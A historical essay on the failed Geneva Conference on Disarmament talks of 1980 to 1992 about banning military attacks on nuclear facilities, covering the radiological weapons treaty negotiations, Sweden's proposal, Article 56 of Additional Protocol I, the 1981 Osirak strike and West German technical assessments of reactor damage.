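# The Failed Geneva Talks on Banning Attacks on Nuclear Facilities

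## The forum, the weapon and the existing law

Between 1980 and 1992, governments at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva discussed banning military attacks on nuclear facilities, such as power reactors and stores of spent fuel. Sweden led the effort. Most of the discussion took place during negotiations on a treaty against radiological weapons, which harm people by spreading radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion. The negotiators drafted articles for a ban on attacks but disagreed about which facilities it should cover and whether it belonged in the radiological weapons treaty. They concluded neither an agreement banning attacks nor the radiological weapons treaty.

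A country that runs nuclear power stations keeps a great deal of radioactive material at fixed, publicly known sites, and an enemy could release part of it with ordinary bombs. The laws of war had dealt with this danger specifically only since 1977, and only in part. A rule against attacks on AI compute (the data centres and specialised chips that train and run large AI models) would raise some of the same questions, starting with which sites deserve protection when many of them may also serve an army.

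### How the Conference worked

The Conference grew out of the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978 and began work in January 1979. It was called the Committee on Disarmament until 1984, according to *New Types and Systems of WMD* by Zaleski (2011), who was the Conference's secretary until 2009.

The Committee on Disarmament had forty members in 1980, the five nuclear powers and thirty-five other states. The Western group had ten members, including Japan and Australia, and the Eastern group, led by the Soviet Union, had eight. The largest bloc was the Group of 21, made up of neutral and non-aligned states and listed in a footnote to the Committee's *Report to the United Nations General Assembly* (1980). It included India, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and only two European states, Sweden and Yugoslavia. China took its seat in 1980, according to the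 Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Horibe's *Multilateral Negotiations on a Treaty for the Prohibition of Armed Attacks* (2023), a Japanese study that reconstructs the talks from official documents, places China in no group.

Members decided everything by consensus under rule 18 of the rules of procedure that the Committee on Disarmament (1979) wrote for itself, so in practice one objection could stop a decision. The Acronym Institute notes that members today read the rule as giving each state a veto, and that an objector need not give reasons. A majority also could not vote a proposal down. If members could not decide on the substance of an item, rule 21 had them consider taking it up again later, so an idea could remain under discussion for years with little prospect of adoption.

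The members needed consensus on procedure as well as substance. Each February they adopted an agenda for the year. They could then set up working groups, each with its own mandate, for that session only. On 17 March 1980 they agreed to a working group on radiological weapons for that year, and on 22 April they appointed its chairman, Imre Komives of Hungary. The group put off its substantive work until 16 June and finished on 1 August, after sixteen meetings. It recommended that the Conference set up a further group in 1981, whose mandate members would have to agree on again. Any state could therefore reopen the question each year of whether the talks should continue and what they should cover. In 1984 the Group of 21 urged a change in the rules to prevent states from using consensus to block the creation of working groups, but consensus remains the rule.

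Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from the annual reports to the General Assembly. Members had to approve these by consensus too, and rule 25 required the drafters to reflect every member's position faithfully. As a result, the 1980 account of the radiological weapons debate often uses phrases like "the view was expressed", and readers can rarely tell which government held which view. Horibe used working papers and American government reports to establish governments' positions.

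### What a radiological weapon was

The standard UN definition of "weapons of mass destruction" dates from August 1948. The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments had excluded atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction from its remit, so it had to define what it had excluded. Its definition covered "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. According to the commission's *Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948), the American delegation proposed the definition because the commission needed to know which arms it was responsible for. The Soviet delegation opposed it as an artificial division of a single problem. By the time of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), "radioactive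 material weapons" were usually called radiological weapons.

The weapon was thus on the official list with the atomic bomb, but no state was known to possess one, and Horibe adds that none was planning to build one. Governments were worried about the spread of nuclear energy and the growing stock of radioactive material that came with it. In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly submitted the elements of a treaty (the joint proposal), which they meant to stop the weapon before anyone made it. Some delegations in 1980 doubted that the weapon could ever exist as a distinct type.

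The drafts defined a radiological weapon by its purpose. A 1983 text that Zaleski quotes covers any device "specifically designed to employ radioactive material by disseminating it" to cause destruction, damage or injury through the radiation from its decay, as well as radioactive material specifically prepared for such use. A canister of radioactive dust with a bursting charge would qualify, but an ordinary bomb that breaks open a reactor would not, even if people downwind suffered the same injuries, because neither the bomb nor the reactor has that purpose. To close this gap, Sweden proposed a broader concept, radiological warfare, which covered any hostile release of radioactive material.

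### Which facilities hold the radioactivity

Nuclear facilities differ greatly in how much radioactivity they contain, and their size or cost is a poor guide. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. Once a reactor starts up, the splitting of uranium atoms produces isotopes such as iodine-131 and caesium-137, which decay much faster than uranium and so give off far more radiation. An operating power reactor therefore contains a very large amount of radioactivity. Its fuel also keeps producing heat after shutdown, so an attacker might cause a release by cutting off the power or water needed for cooling, without hitting the reactor itself.

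Spent fuel keeps its long-lived radioactivity in storage. Reprocessing plants dissolve it in acid to recover plutonium and unused uranium, leaving an intensely radioactive liquid that ends up in waste stores. The list that the Geneva drafters eventually considered included spent fuel stores, reprocessing plants and waste stores, along with plants that make or use very strong sources of gamma radiation.

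A reactor that has never run holds little radioactive material. So does an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. The plant holds only uranium, usually as uranium hexafluoride gas, and a leak would be mainly a chemical hazard. Horibe reports that in 1992 the drafters were considering a threshold of 10¹⁷ becquerels (decays per second) for spent fuel stores, reprocessing plants and waste stores. Natural uranium has an activity of about 25 million becquerels per kilogram, so it would take roughly four million tonnes to reach that threshold. Enriched uranium is more radioactive, but not by nearly enough for a plant to come close.

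The consequences of a strike could also range from costly repairs to catastrophe, depending on how the reactor was built. Horibe cites Burrus Carnahan, who pointed out in an American law journal in 1992 that Western reactors generally stood inside concrete containment structures that could survive considerable battle damage before releasing any radioactive material. Many Soviet and East European reactors had no such structures, as the 1986 Chernobyl accident had shown.

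An enemy's reasons for attacking a nuclear facility have little to do with how much radioactivity the attack would release. A state that fears its neighbour is working on nuclear weapons will want to destroy enrichment plants, which can make uranium for bombs, and new reactors before they produce any plutonium. Bombing these targets releases little radioactivity. A ban justified only by the danger of fallout would therefore leave out some of the most likely targets, and anyone who wants to include them needs another justification, such as the facility's peaceful purpose.

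Safeguards are the usual evidence of peaceful purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs them to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Governments declare what they hold, inspectors count and measure it, and seals and cameras monitor it between visits. Safeguards can detect a diversion but can't prevent one, and they don't protect against theft or air raids.

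Safeguards coverage was uneven in 1980. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the nuclear powers did not. India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil had stayed out of the treaty and accepted safeguards only on particular plants. A ban covering only safeguarded facilities would have left out some of what these four Group of 21 members had built. Safeguards were already contentious in the 1980 working group, where Sweden proposed studying how they might apply to a radiological weapons treaty and other delegations refused.

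### Article 56 and the general rules

Two bodies of law already applied to attacks on nuclear facilities. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force against other states, and self-defence is the main exception. The law of armed conflict governs how states may fight once a war has begun, whoever started it. Its main modern text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977 (United Nations, 1979). It came into force in December 1978, little more than a year before the Geneva working group first met.

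The Protocol contains two general rules that apply to any target. Distinction means forces may attack only military objectives, which are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. A power station can be a military objective if it supplies bases or arms factories, even if it also supplies hospitals. Proportionality means forces may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander makes this judgment before the attack, and nobody has set a numerical threshold for "excessive".

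Article 56 adds a stricter rule for dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". Under paragraph 1, forces may not attack them, even where they are military objectives, if the attack may release "dangerous forces" (water or radioactivity) and so cause severe losses among civilians. A large military gain does not make such an attack lawful. The same rule protects other military objectives at or near the site, such as a depot beside the fence, if attacking them could have the same result.

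The condition about severe losses narrows the rule considerably. When researchers at Yale Law School applied the rule to the conduct of Russian forces at a nuclear power plant, they had testimony of shooting on the site but still wanted further evidence of how the shooting could have led to a dangerous release and severe civilian losses.

Under paragraph 2, a nuclear power station loses its special protection only if it provides electricity "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Occasional supply to a barracks would hardly count as regular. If the attacker could cut the transmission lines instead, an attack on the station is not the only way. But a national grid supplies the army along with everyone else, and the article does not define how much military use is significant. A dam or dyke loses its protection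 only if it is also used for something other than its normal function. Military objectives near any of these sites lose their protection under the same two conditions as a power station.

Even then, under paragraph 3, civilians keep all their other legal protections, and the attacker must take all practical precautions to avoid a release. Paragraph 4 forbids attacks on these sites as reprisals. Under paragraph 5, the parties to a conflict must try not to place military objectives nearby, though they may install weapons that serve only to defend the site. Paragraph 7 lets them mark the site with three bright orange circles in a row. *Works and installations containing dangerous forces*, a glossary entry from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the sign as compulsory, but the treaty makes it optional, and an unmarked site has the same protection.

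The largest gap is that the Protocol's list of protected sites is closed. It excludes research reactors, reprocessing plants and separate stores of spent fuel or waste, however much radioactivity they hold. A writer on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, calls the protection "underinclusive" for this reason. Sweden made the same complaint in Geneva and also objected to the exceptions. Only the general rules protect the excluded facilities. The Protocol also binds only the states that join it, which the United States never did. Customary law, which binds all states, has a looser rule for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, requiring attackers to take particular care.

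Paragraph 6 of Article 56 urges governments to conclude further agreements to give such objects additional protection. Supporters of a new ban could fairly claim to be taking up this invitation. But the paragraph names no forum, and in 1980 delegations in Geneva drew opposite conclusions from the article as a whole. Some wanted the radiological weapons treaty to explicitly prohibit deliberate attacks on reactors and other nuclear fuel facilities. Others replied that Article 56 already contained a similar prohibition.

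## Sweden asks for a ban on attacks, 1969 to early 1981

United Nations efforts to prohibit radiological weapons began in 1969, ten years before the Conference started work, when Malta raised the subject. That December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 2602 C, which called for controls on "radiological methods of warfare conducted independently of nuclear explosions" (United Nations, 1985). That wording could cover any hostile use of radioactivity, even without a specially built weapon. Sweden later argued for much the same scope.

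The Assembly addressed its request to the Conference's predecessor, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. The Netherlands responded in 1970 with a working paper that concluded radiological warfare was possible in theory but had little or no practical significance. That August, Sweden's delegation reported that its National Defence Research Institute had looked into the matter and agreed. According to Zaleski, the members endorsed the Dutch conclusion and decided only to follow further developments.

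A Soviet proposal revived the subject. In 1975 the Soviet Union called for a treaty banning all new types of weapons of mass destruction, but its draft did not define them. Western governments refused to ban weapons that nobody could specify, and wanted a separate treaty for each weapon, with a definite scope and a way to check compliance.

Radiological weapons suited both approaches. The Soviet Union included them in a list of examples in 1977, along with weapons using particle beams and infrasound. Western governments could treat them as a specific weapon because the 1948 UN definition had already named them. The United States had told the General Assembly in 1976 that an agreement on them seemed worthwhile because radioactive material was spreading. The two governments opened bilateral talks in 1977 and agreed later that year to bring a joint text to Geneva.

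The General Assembly's special session on disarmament endorsed the plan in 1978. Paragraph 76 of its Final Document stated that a convention on radiological weapons "should be concluded", while paragraph 77 stated only that specific agreements on other new weapons "could be concluded". Every member of the Conference, including those that saw little use in the treaty, could therefore point to a UN commitment to negotiate it.

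### The joint proposal of July 1979

Presidents Carter and Brezhnev announced in June 1979 that they had agreed on the main elements of the treaty. They were meeting in Vienna, where they also signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. On 10 July their delegates presented the joint proposal in Geneva as two parallel documents, CD/31 and CD/32. The Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979) shows that both sides hoped to have a text before the General Assembly that autumn.

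The first three paragraphs contained the main obligations:

- Under paragraph I, parties would undertake not to develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or possess, or use radiological weapons.
- Paragraph II defined the weapon by its purpose, in terms close to those of the 1983 text, and excluded nuclear explosives.
- Paragraph III prohibited the deliberate spreading of other radioactive material to cause destruction, damage or injury by radiation, again leaving out material that a nuclear explosion had produced.

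Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet delegate, said the third paragraph was necessary because many countries used radioactive material for legitimate purposes, and someone might turn such material against people without it being clear whether it counted as a radiological weapon. Adrian Fisher, the American delegate, gave the example of spreading material from a reactor's spent fuel rods over an area to make it impassable, or over a populated area to kill people or force them out.

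Paragraph III therefore banned an act, whatever equipment the attacker used. Bombing a reactor to contaminate the surrounding country might arguably have broken it, but bombing the same reactor to cut off electricity would not have, because the attacker would have lacked the required purpose. Both delegates also made matching statements that the treaty would restrict only those uses of radioactive material or radiation that the parties had expressly given up. If the treaty did not mention attacks on reactors, a government could cite these statements to argue that the treaty did not cover them.

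The other paragraphs were more routine. Parties would not help others break the treaty and would guard against the loss or diversion of radioactive material. Peaceful uses would remain unrestricted. A party that suspected another of a breach could consult that party, ask a consultative committee of experts to establish the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council, where both sponsors had a veto.

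The USSR and the United States also took the proposal to the General Assembly in a joint draft resolution, *Conclusion of an international convention prohibiting the development, production, stockpiling and use* (1979). In December the Assembly asked the Conference to reach agreement as soon as possible.

### A low priority for most members

Hungary, a Soviet ally, welcomed the joint proposal on the day it appeared, but acknowledged that no state had radiological weapons and few could develop them. Poland's delegate argued for banning new weapons of mass destruction in general before they existed. If governments waited for proof of a weapon, he said, they would end up trying to get rid of arms that armies already had, as they were doing with chemical and nuclear weapons.

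Other members agreed that the weapon did not exist but drew a different conclusion. Horibe reports that Japan argued that progress on nuclear disarmament was far more urgent, and that members of the Group of 21 said the subject was far from deserving priority. Many delegations thought the superpowers were offering to give up a weapon they didn't have while keeping their nuclear arsenals. Horibe points out that the two sponsors together had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads at the time and were still adding to them.

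However, the Group of 21 did not try to block the talks. On 26 February 1980 it asked for working groups on five subjects: a nuclear test ban, security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, a comprehensive disarmament programme and radiological weapons, which it considered a minor subject. That year the Conference set up all of them except the one on the test ban, which the Group cared about most and members had long called a matter of the highest priority. The Committee on Disarmament (1982) reported to the General Assembly that members tried again in 1981 to set up that group and again found no consensus.

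Brazil was still complaining about this in April 1981, at a meeting on radiological weapons. Its ambassador, de Souza e Silva, asked members to imagine the dismay at the United Nations if the Conference could produce only a text on weapons that did not exist and that some experts thought never would. He also argued that defining radiological weapons as everything except nuclear explosives would imply that nuclear weapons were acceptable. He wanted the treaty to include an explicit commitment to nuclear disarmament, which the sponsors had not offered.

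### Sweden's argument

Sweden shared these doubts, but while Brazil wanted to use the treaty to advance nuclear disarmament, Sweden wanted it to cover a kind of radiological warfare that an army could actually carry out.

On 26 February 1980, Ambassador Lidgard, who led the Swedish delegation, gave his government's first detailed comments on the joint proposal. According to the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Sixty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1980), he began by saying that recent studies had essentially confirmed the conclusion Sweden reached in 1970, and that the danger from radiological weapons was limited compared with that from the radioactivity that nuclear weapons produce. Sweden would still negotiate because paragraph 76 called for a convention, but it wanted to survey the whole related field to make the negotiations worthwhile.

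Turning to paragraph III, he pointed out that a wartime attack on a reactor or another fuel-cycle facility could release dangerous substances and cause considerably more harm than spreading them directly. He asked members to take this into account in that paragraph or in the treaty's general scope. He said the ban should have no "operational exceptions" and should cover every facility containing large amounts of radioactive material.

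Lidgard also wanted the first review conference after five years instead of ten, and he objected that permanent members of the Security Council could veto any complaint. Of his requests, only the one about reactors would have changed what the treaty covered.

Sweden had some support from the start. According to Horibe, Belgium also raised the question of wartime attacks on reactors and other fuel-cycle facilities, and argued with Sweden that the ban should cover all facilities with large amounts of radioactive material. Belgium belonged to NATO, so the idea did not come only from the neutral and non-aligned states, but it was Sweden that developed it into a proposal.

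Sweden asked for the ban in two papers, which together called for a treaty against radiological warfare as a whole, banning both the weapons and attacks on civilian nuclear installations. The first, dated 30 June 1980, proposed that Article III of the treaty explicitly mention attacks on nuclear installations as "the main source of radiological warfare". The second was a memorandum dated 13 March 1981. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Issues Relating to a Prohibition of Attacks Against Nuclear Facilities* (1982) summarises both, though West Germany wanted to deal with attacks in a separate agreement.

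Lidgard set out the reasoning in full in a speech on 7 April 1981, reproduced in the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the One Hundred and Twenty-Second Meeting* (1981). He first tried to show that nobody could build a useful radiological weapon. He asked members to imagine taking all the fuel out of a power reactor with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts, letting it cool for a month and grinding it to powder. The fuel would weigh about 150 tons and have an activity of about 1,000 million curies (3.7 × 10¹⁹ becquerels), several hundred times the threshold that the drafters were considering in 1992 for spent fuel stores.

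An army could use this powder to deny an enemy only four square kilometres of ground at 1,000 rads an hour, a level that would kill almost anyone who stayed for an hour. It would also need several hundred tons of shielding, without which, Lidgard said, the material would kill the army's own soldiers long before it reached the enemy.

Sweden had repeatedly asked the sponsors for technical evidence that the weapon was feasible. According to Lidgard, only one delegation had ever offered any, pointing out that one ton of the isotope scandium-46 could bar access to about 1,000 square kilometres. Lidgard accepted the figure but replied that this ton would have an activity of 34,000 million curies, thirty-four times that of the reactor fuel, and that making it would take every reactor then installed in the world.

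Others had suggested in 1980 that an attacker might lightly contaminate a wide area so that many people fell ill later. Lidgard answered that this would have no military value because the effects would take ten to twenty years to appear. This reply is weaker than the others, because an attacker who wanted to frighten people or force them to leave, rather than gain an advantage in battle, might not care about the delay.

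His second argument was that attacking a reactor avoids the weapon's two main problems, production and delivery, because the victim has already made the radioactive material and put it within reach, often near large towns. The material is also fresher, since a working core contains short-lived isotopes that would largely have decayed by the time anyone could put old fuel into a weapon.

Lidgard compared the results with those of nuclear explosions, saying that a 1,000-megawatt station produces as much radioactive material each day as a 60-kiloton atomic bomb. His figure is about right. Such a station generates about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules a day, the energy of about 62 kilotons of TNT. Since the heat comes from splitting atoms, the station produces roughly as many radioactive fragments each day as a fission bomb of that size.

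The immediate radioactive effects of an attack could match the fallout from a 20-kiloton bomb exploded on the ground, and the long-term effects could be orders of magnitude worse. People would die across an area of the order of 100 square kilometres, depending on the weather. A surrounding area of the order of 1,000 square kilometres would have to remain empty for a long time.

His comparison of a reactor attack with a radiological weapon was less exact. The four square kilometres for the powdered fuel were an area that troops could not enter without very quickly receiving a fatal dose. The 100 square kilometres for the damaged reactor apparently included anywhere that exposure would be lethal, however long it took. Measured the same way, the two areas would differ less. The reactor figures also assumed that the attack exposed the core, which a strong containment building might prevent. Neither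 point makes the radiological weapon practical, since his objections about producing and handling it still stand.

Sweden had studied the danger at its own Barsebäck plant, in the far south of the country, where the reactors had a combined output of 1,160 megawatts. The zone at risk of lethal contamination covered about 5,000 square kilometres and had about a million inhabitants. This zone is much larger than the area a single release would make lethal, presumably because nobody can predict the wind direction. Lidgard told the other delegations that he could easily name the populations living in similar zones in Central Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States. Some of those zones crossed borders.

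Outside the Conference, the American researcher Bennett Ramberg argued, as Lidgard did, that a country that builds reactors also gives its enemy a possible weapon. His book *Destruction of Nuclear Energy Facilities in War* came out in 1980, and a new edition appeared in 1984 as *Nuclear Power Plants as Weapons for the Enemy*.

Lidgard used these two findings against the joint proposal. The sponsors had exempted nuclear weapons, the most effective means of waging radiological war. Without Sweden's amendment, the treaty would also exempt attacks on nuclear power stations, the next most effective means. "Only the impossible method of using special radiological weapons will be forbidden," he said.

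Some delegations wanted to approve the joint proposal quickly to prove that the Conference could produce agreements. Lidgard thought this would damage the Conference's reputation. He argued that after years without results, outside governments would see such a treaty as a sham, and that the Conference should send the United Nations only agreements that its members could honestly call important. Horibe reports that other members of the Group of 21 later took up the argument, warning against an empty treaty on a weapon that nobody had or even planned.

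### Filling the gaps in Article 56

Some delegations had answered Sweden that Article 56 of Additional Protocol I already dealt with attacks on nuclear power stations. Lidgard replied that the article covered only stations that generate electricity, so it did not protect reprocessing plants or stores of spent fuel or waste. He added that it was meant only to protect civilians in the vicinity, and that in some cases it allowed military considerations to prevail over humanitarian ones. He said a ban on radiological warfare should cover every important risk and have "no loopholes".

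The first criticism is hard to dispute, because the article's list of protected sites is closed. The second is weaker, partly because Lidgard said later in the same speech that an attacker could stop a station's power supply without hitting the reactor, and without much extra effort. He wanted to reassure governments that they would lose little by accepting the ban. If he was right, the exception in Article 56 would seldom apply, since it requires that an attack on the station be the only feasible way to end its military use. Sweden could still object that the attacker makes that judgment, in the middle of a war.

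Lidgard's reassurance was flawed. He said that only a direct hit on the reactor would cause a release of the size he had described, but an attacker who destroys a station's outgoing power lines may also cut off the electricity needed for cooling. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a large release at Fukushima by knocking out the power for cooling.

Other delegations had objected that a ban on attacks was a rule of war and did not belong in a disarmament treaty. Lidgard answered that paragraph III of the joint proposal was also a rule of war, because it would forbid an act in combat. He said that disarmament agreements sometimes contained such rules, and that this treaty had even more reason to because the weapon it banned would probably never exist.

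Lidgard also had to explain how the treaty would avoid protecting military sites. The Swedish memorandum had argued that hardly any military installations on land contained intense radioactivity, so governments would give up no important military option. In April he offered to limit the ban explicitly to civilian facilities, about which the IAEA already published extensive data. If members wanted more certainty, a state could tell the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps its documents, which facilities it wanted to protect and where they were, and mark them with the sign from the 1977 Protocol. The register in the later drafts worked in much the same way.

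Because Sweden based its case on radioactivity, the amendment did not cover enrichment plants or reactors that had not yet received fuel, even if they were entirely civilian. Lidgard did not have to defend this limit in early 1981, because his critics were objecting that the ban went too far.

### Why Sweden took the lead

Historians have described Sweden's general role in disarmament more than its reasons for this proposal. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) attributes Sweden's standing since the 1960s to "committed politicians, skilled diplomats, technical competence and high ambitions". Technical competence helped with this proposal. Lidgard said that Swedish institutions had studied radiological weapons since the early 1950s and that not every delegation could carry out such studies.

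Sweden's geography probably mattered too. The country was neutral and had reactors of its own, but it lay near countries that would be at war if NATO and the Soviet bloc fought, so it could suffer from an attack on a neighbour's reactor even if it stayed out of the war. Nuclear safety was also a prominent issue at home. Swedes voted in a referendum on the future of nuclear power in March 1980, between Lidgard's first speech and the June proposal, although he didn't mention the referendum in either speech.

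Sweden may also have seen a tactical opportunity. Both superpowers wanted the radiological weapons treaty, and under the consensus rule they could not conclude it in Geneva over Sweden's objection. That gave Sweden some leverage, but only while the superpowers wanted the treaty more than they disliked adding a ban on attacks to it.

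## The bombing of Osirak and the dispute over one treaty or two, 1981 to 1982

On 7 June 1981, two months after Lidgard's speech, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq about twenty kilometres from Baghdad. According to Horibe, it was the first reactor ever destroyed in an armed attack. Iran had tried to hit Osirak in September 1980, in the first weeks of its war with Iraq, but did not damage it. Other governments paid little attention to the Iranian raid because Iran never admitted it and Iraq, fearing for its army's morale, denied that the target was a nuclear site.

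Osirak would have had a thermal output of about 40 megawatts and generated no electricity. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Israel struck before the Iraqis had loaded any fuel, so the bombing caused no radiation harm. The Israeli government said one reason for not waiting was that bombing a working reactor would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. It probably overstated the danger, because Osirak would have had only about a seventy-fifth of the thermal power of the station in Lidgard's example. But the reasoning was awkward for Sweden, because if only the fear of fallout protects reactors, a government that wants to destroy one has a reason to do it early.

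Israel also claimed that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons with the reactor, and that the strike was self-defence against their future use. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far a state may act before an attack begins. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, in which it strongly condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future.

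In the same resolution, the Council called the attack, which the IAEA's governing board had also condemned, a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system. It recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and urged Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. It considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions.

The Council treated the strike as an unlawful use of force, so it needed no special rule about reactors to condemn it. A ban on attacking nuclear facilities would make more difference in a war where the state bombing them was lawfully defending itself.

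None of the special rules then in force or under discussion would have covered Osirak. It was not a power station, so Article 56 did not protect it, and neither Israel nor Iraq had joined the Protocol anyway. Sweden's amendment would not have applied either, because the reactor had not yet been fuelled.

### Fallout or peaceful use

Horibe reports that after the strike the Group of 21 pressed harder for a ban on attacks within the radiological weapons treaty, because the threat Sweden had described now looked real. According to Zaleski, the opponents still thought Sweden's amendment would enlarge the treaty and prolong the negotiations.

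Sweden wanted a ban to prevent the release of radioactivity. The strike led some other governments to want one that protected peaceful nuclear programmes, even where an attack would release very little. The two aims required different lists of protected facilities, and by the spring of 1982 delegations were arguing about both the list and the form of the treaty.

A special report that the Committee on Disarmament (1982) adopted in April describes the dispute over form, which diplomats came to call linkage. Some delegations thought a radiological weapons treaty was the right legal framework for a promise not to attack nuclear facilities. Others thought such a promise fell outside the treaty, and that negotiating both together would make agreement on either impracticable. The two sides still disagreed about whether Additional Protocol I was enough and whether the Conference had the authority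 to add to it.

In February 1982, the Conference made Henning Wegener, the West German ambassador, chairman of the working group. On 15 March the group accepted his suggestion of separate meetings on attacks and on "traditional" radiological weapons, the subject of the joint proposal. It adopted the arrangement only as a "procedural hypothesis" that would not bind later decisions. Even so, some delegations insisted that negotiations on attacks had not begun, and others would take part only in exploratory talks. Those who wanted a single treaty asked for equal treatment of the two subjects. The group then held three meetings on each subject, and one delegation stayed away from those on attacks.

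At those meetings, some delegations explained on technical grounds that attacks on power reactors above a certain size, reprocessing plants, and stores of spent fuel and waste could cause mass destruction. Other facilities, they said, held too little radioactive material or none. Several governments concluded that the ban should cover only facilities above a minimum inventory of radioactivity and, for reactors, a minimum thermal power. Supporters of this mass destruction criterion foresaw serious and perhaps insurmountable difficulties in protecting every facility.

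They also argued that banning attacks on facilities that could cause no radiological damage would discourage the peaceful use of nuclear energy, apparently because the public would conclude that every nuclear site was dangerous. Their opponents answered that the restrictive policies of certain industrialised countries, not public opinion, were holding back nuclear energy in developing countries.

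These opponents wanted the ban to be as comprehensive as possible. They said the Israeli strike had severely eroded countries' confidence in their peaceful nuclear programmes and the treaty should restore it. They also said that leaving out research reactors and other small facilities would be "gross discrimination against the developing countries". Pakistan, which was building an enrichment plant outside safeguards, submitted a definition of the facilities to be protected.

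The same delegations also wanted to protect military facilities, arguing that an attack on one could cause as much mass destruction as an attack on a civilian plant. They justified including small civilian facilities by the need for confidence in peaceful programmes. The two arguments were compatible, but each added to the list of targets that other governments would have to give up, including many with military value.

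Both sides quoted Sweden. In a memorandum of 5 April 1982, Sweden wrote that there might be good arguments for protecting all dangerous facilities, "be they civilian, military or dual purpose". Advocates of a comprehensive ban cited this passage. Sweden then pointed to another sentence, in which it had called the political difficulties of protecting military facilities obvious and concluded that the treaty seemingly had to exclude them. Sweden was still looking for a ban that enough governments would ratify.

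Some delegations objected that a partial ban could legitimise attacks on whatever it left out. The drafters could have met much of this objection by stating that excluded facilities kept their protection under existing law, though this would not have satisfied a government that wanted its research reactor on the list. The three meetings ended without agreement on which facilities to protect.

### What a hit would do to a reactor

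On 2 September 1982 the Federal Republic of Germany introduced a working paper summarising what two West German experts had said at the spring meetings. The paper contains the most detailed account of the physical effects from these two years of talks. It covers power and research reactors (including those that have shut down), spent fuel stores, reprocessing plants, plants that make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, and the containers that carry radioactive material between these sites. It leaves out specifically military installations.

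Engineers design civilian reactors to withstand earthquakes, crashing aircraft and the blast from nearby chemical explosions, and to contain and filter any radioactive material that escapes from the reactor. They do not design them to withstand bombing, but these features give some protection against weapons. Safety standards varied greatly between countries, however, and within a country older plants could be weaker than newer ones. West Germany therefore assumed that a conventional bomb with 1,000 kilograms of TNT would release some radioactive material from at least some existing installations. The amount would depend on how close the bomb hit, the type of weapon, the design of the plant, the chemical and physical form of the material, the weather and how quickly the staff could limit the damage.

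The experts considered only the blast wave of a nuclear explosion, because the bomb's heat and radiation would have no perceptible effect on the concrete containment. An explosion a short distance away might damage the containment and in some circumstances lead to a meltdown, but the effects would follow only hours later. If the explosion wrecked the cooling system, the fuel would melt only after enough water had boiled away to uncover it. An hour after shutdown, the fuel in a station of the size Lidgard described still gives off roughly 40 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about sixty tonnes of water every hour.

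The containment would probably fail at once only if a powerful enough nuclear weapon hit it directly or exploded right beside it. In particularly bad conditions, part of the core would then evaporate. Even so, West Germany expected the weapon's own fallout to be the greater hazard for the first few weeks.

This agrees with Lidgard's claim that a reactor's long-term effects could be far worse than a bomb's. Most of the radioactive fragments from a bomb decay quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate from fallout drops to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. A power reactor runs for months or years, so long-lived isotopes such as caesium-137 build up in it. At Lidgard's rate of 60 kilotons a day, a 1,000-megawatt station contains about as much caesium-137 after a year of running as 22 megatons of fission explosions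 would produce. A release of even a few per cent could therefore contaminate land long after a bomb's fallout had faded.

West Germany was more reassuring about other installations. It said that those with a containment like a reactor's would generally pass into a safe state without electricity or water, because they needed no emergency cooling. This was too optimistic for some of the sites on its own list. Tanks of liquid waste from reprocessing can need constant cooling, and in 1957 one at the Soviet Mayak plant exploded after its cooling failed, contaminating a large area. Spent fuel pools also need water, although operators usually have much longer to restore it than at a reactor that has just shut down.

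### Accidental hits and protective zones

West Germany thought an army was more likely to hit a reactor by accident than on purpose. It acknowledged that an attacker might want to cause a damaging radioactive release with only a few weapons, or to cut off energy to the defender's industry and forces. But the attacker could not predict where the contamination would go, and the contamination might disrupt its own operations. Destroying a reactor in a conventional war would also start an "indirect nuclear war", to which the other side might react unpredictably. The attacker could cut the energy supply without this risk by bombing conventional power stations and transformers. It would probably also want to capture a valuable plant intact.

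States with nuclear weapons did not need the extra radioactivity, and West Germany thought it would be a disadvantage to them. Weapons development was also moving towards precision strikes with limited, predictable effects, and a plan to cause unpredictable contamination would make little sense alongside that.

These arguments suit a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, in which armies would have fought across the land they contaminated. They apply poorly to Osirak, which West Germany did not mention. Israel had no plan to occupy Iraq, and it used precise bombing to destroy the reactor without causing a radioactive release. It wanted to eliminate the reactor itself, so bombing a transformer would not have achieved its aim. A government trying to stop a weapons programme may therefore have good reason to attack a reactor deliberately.

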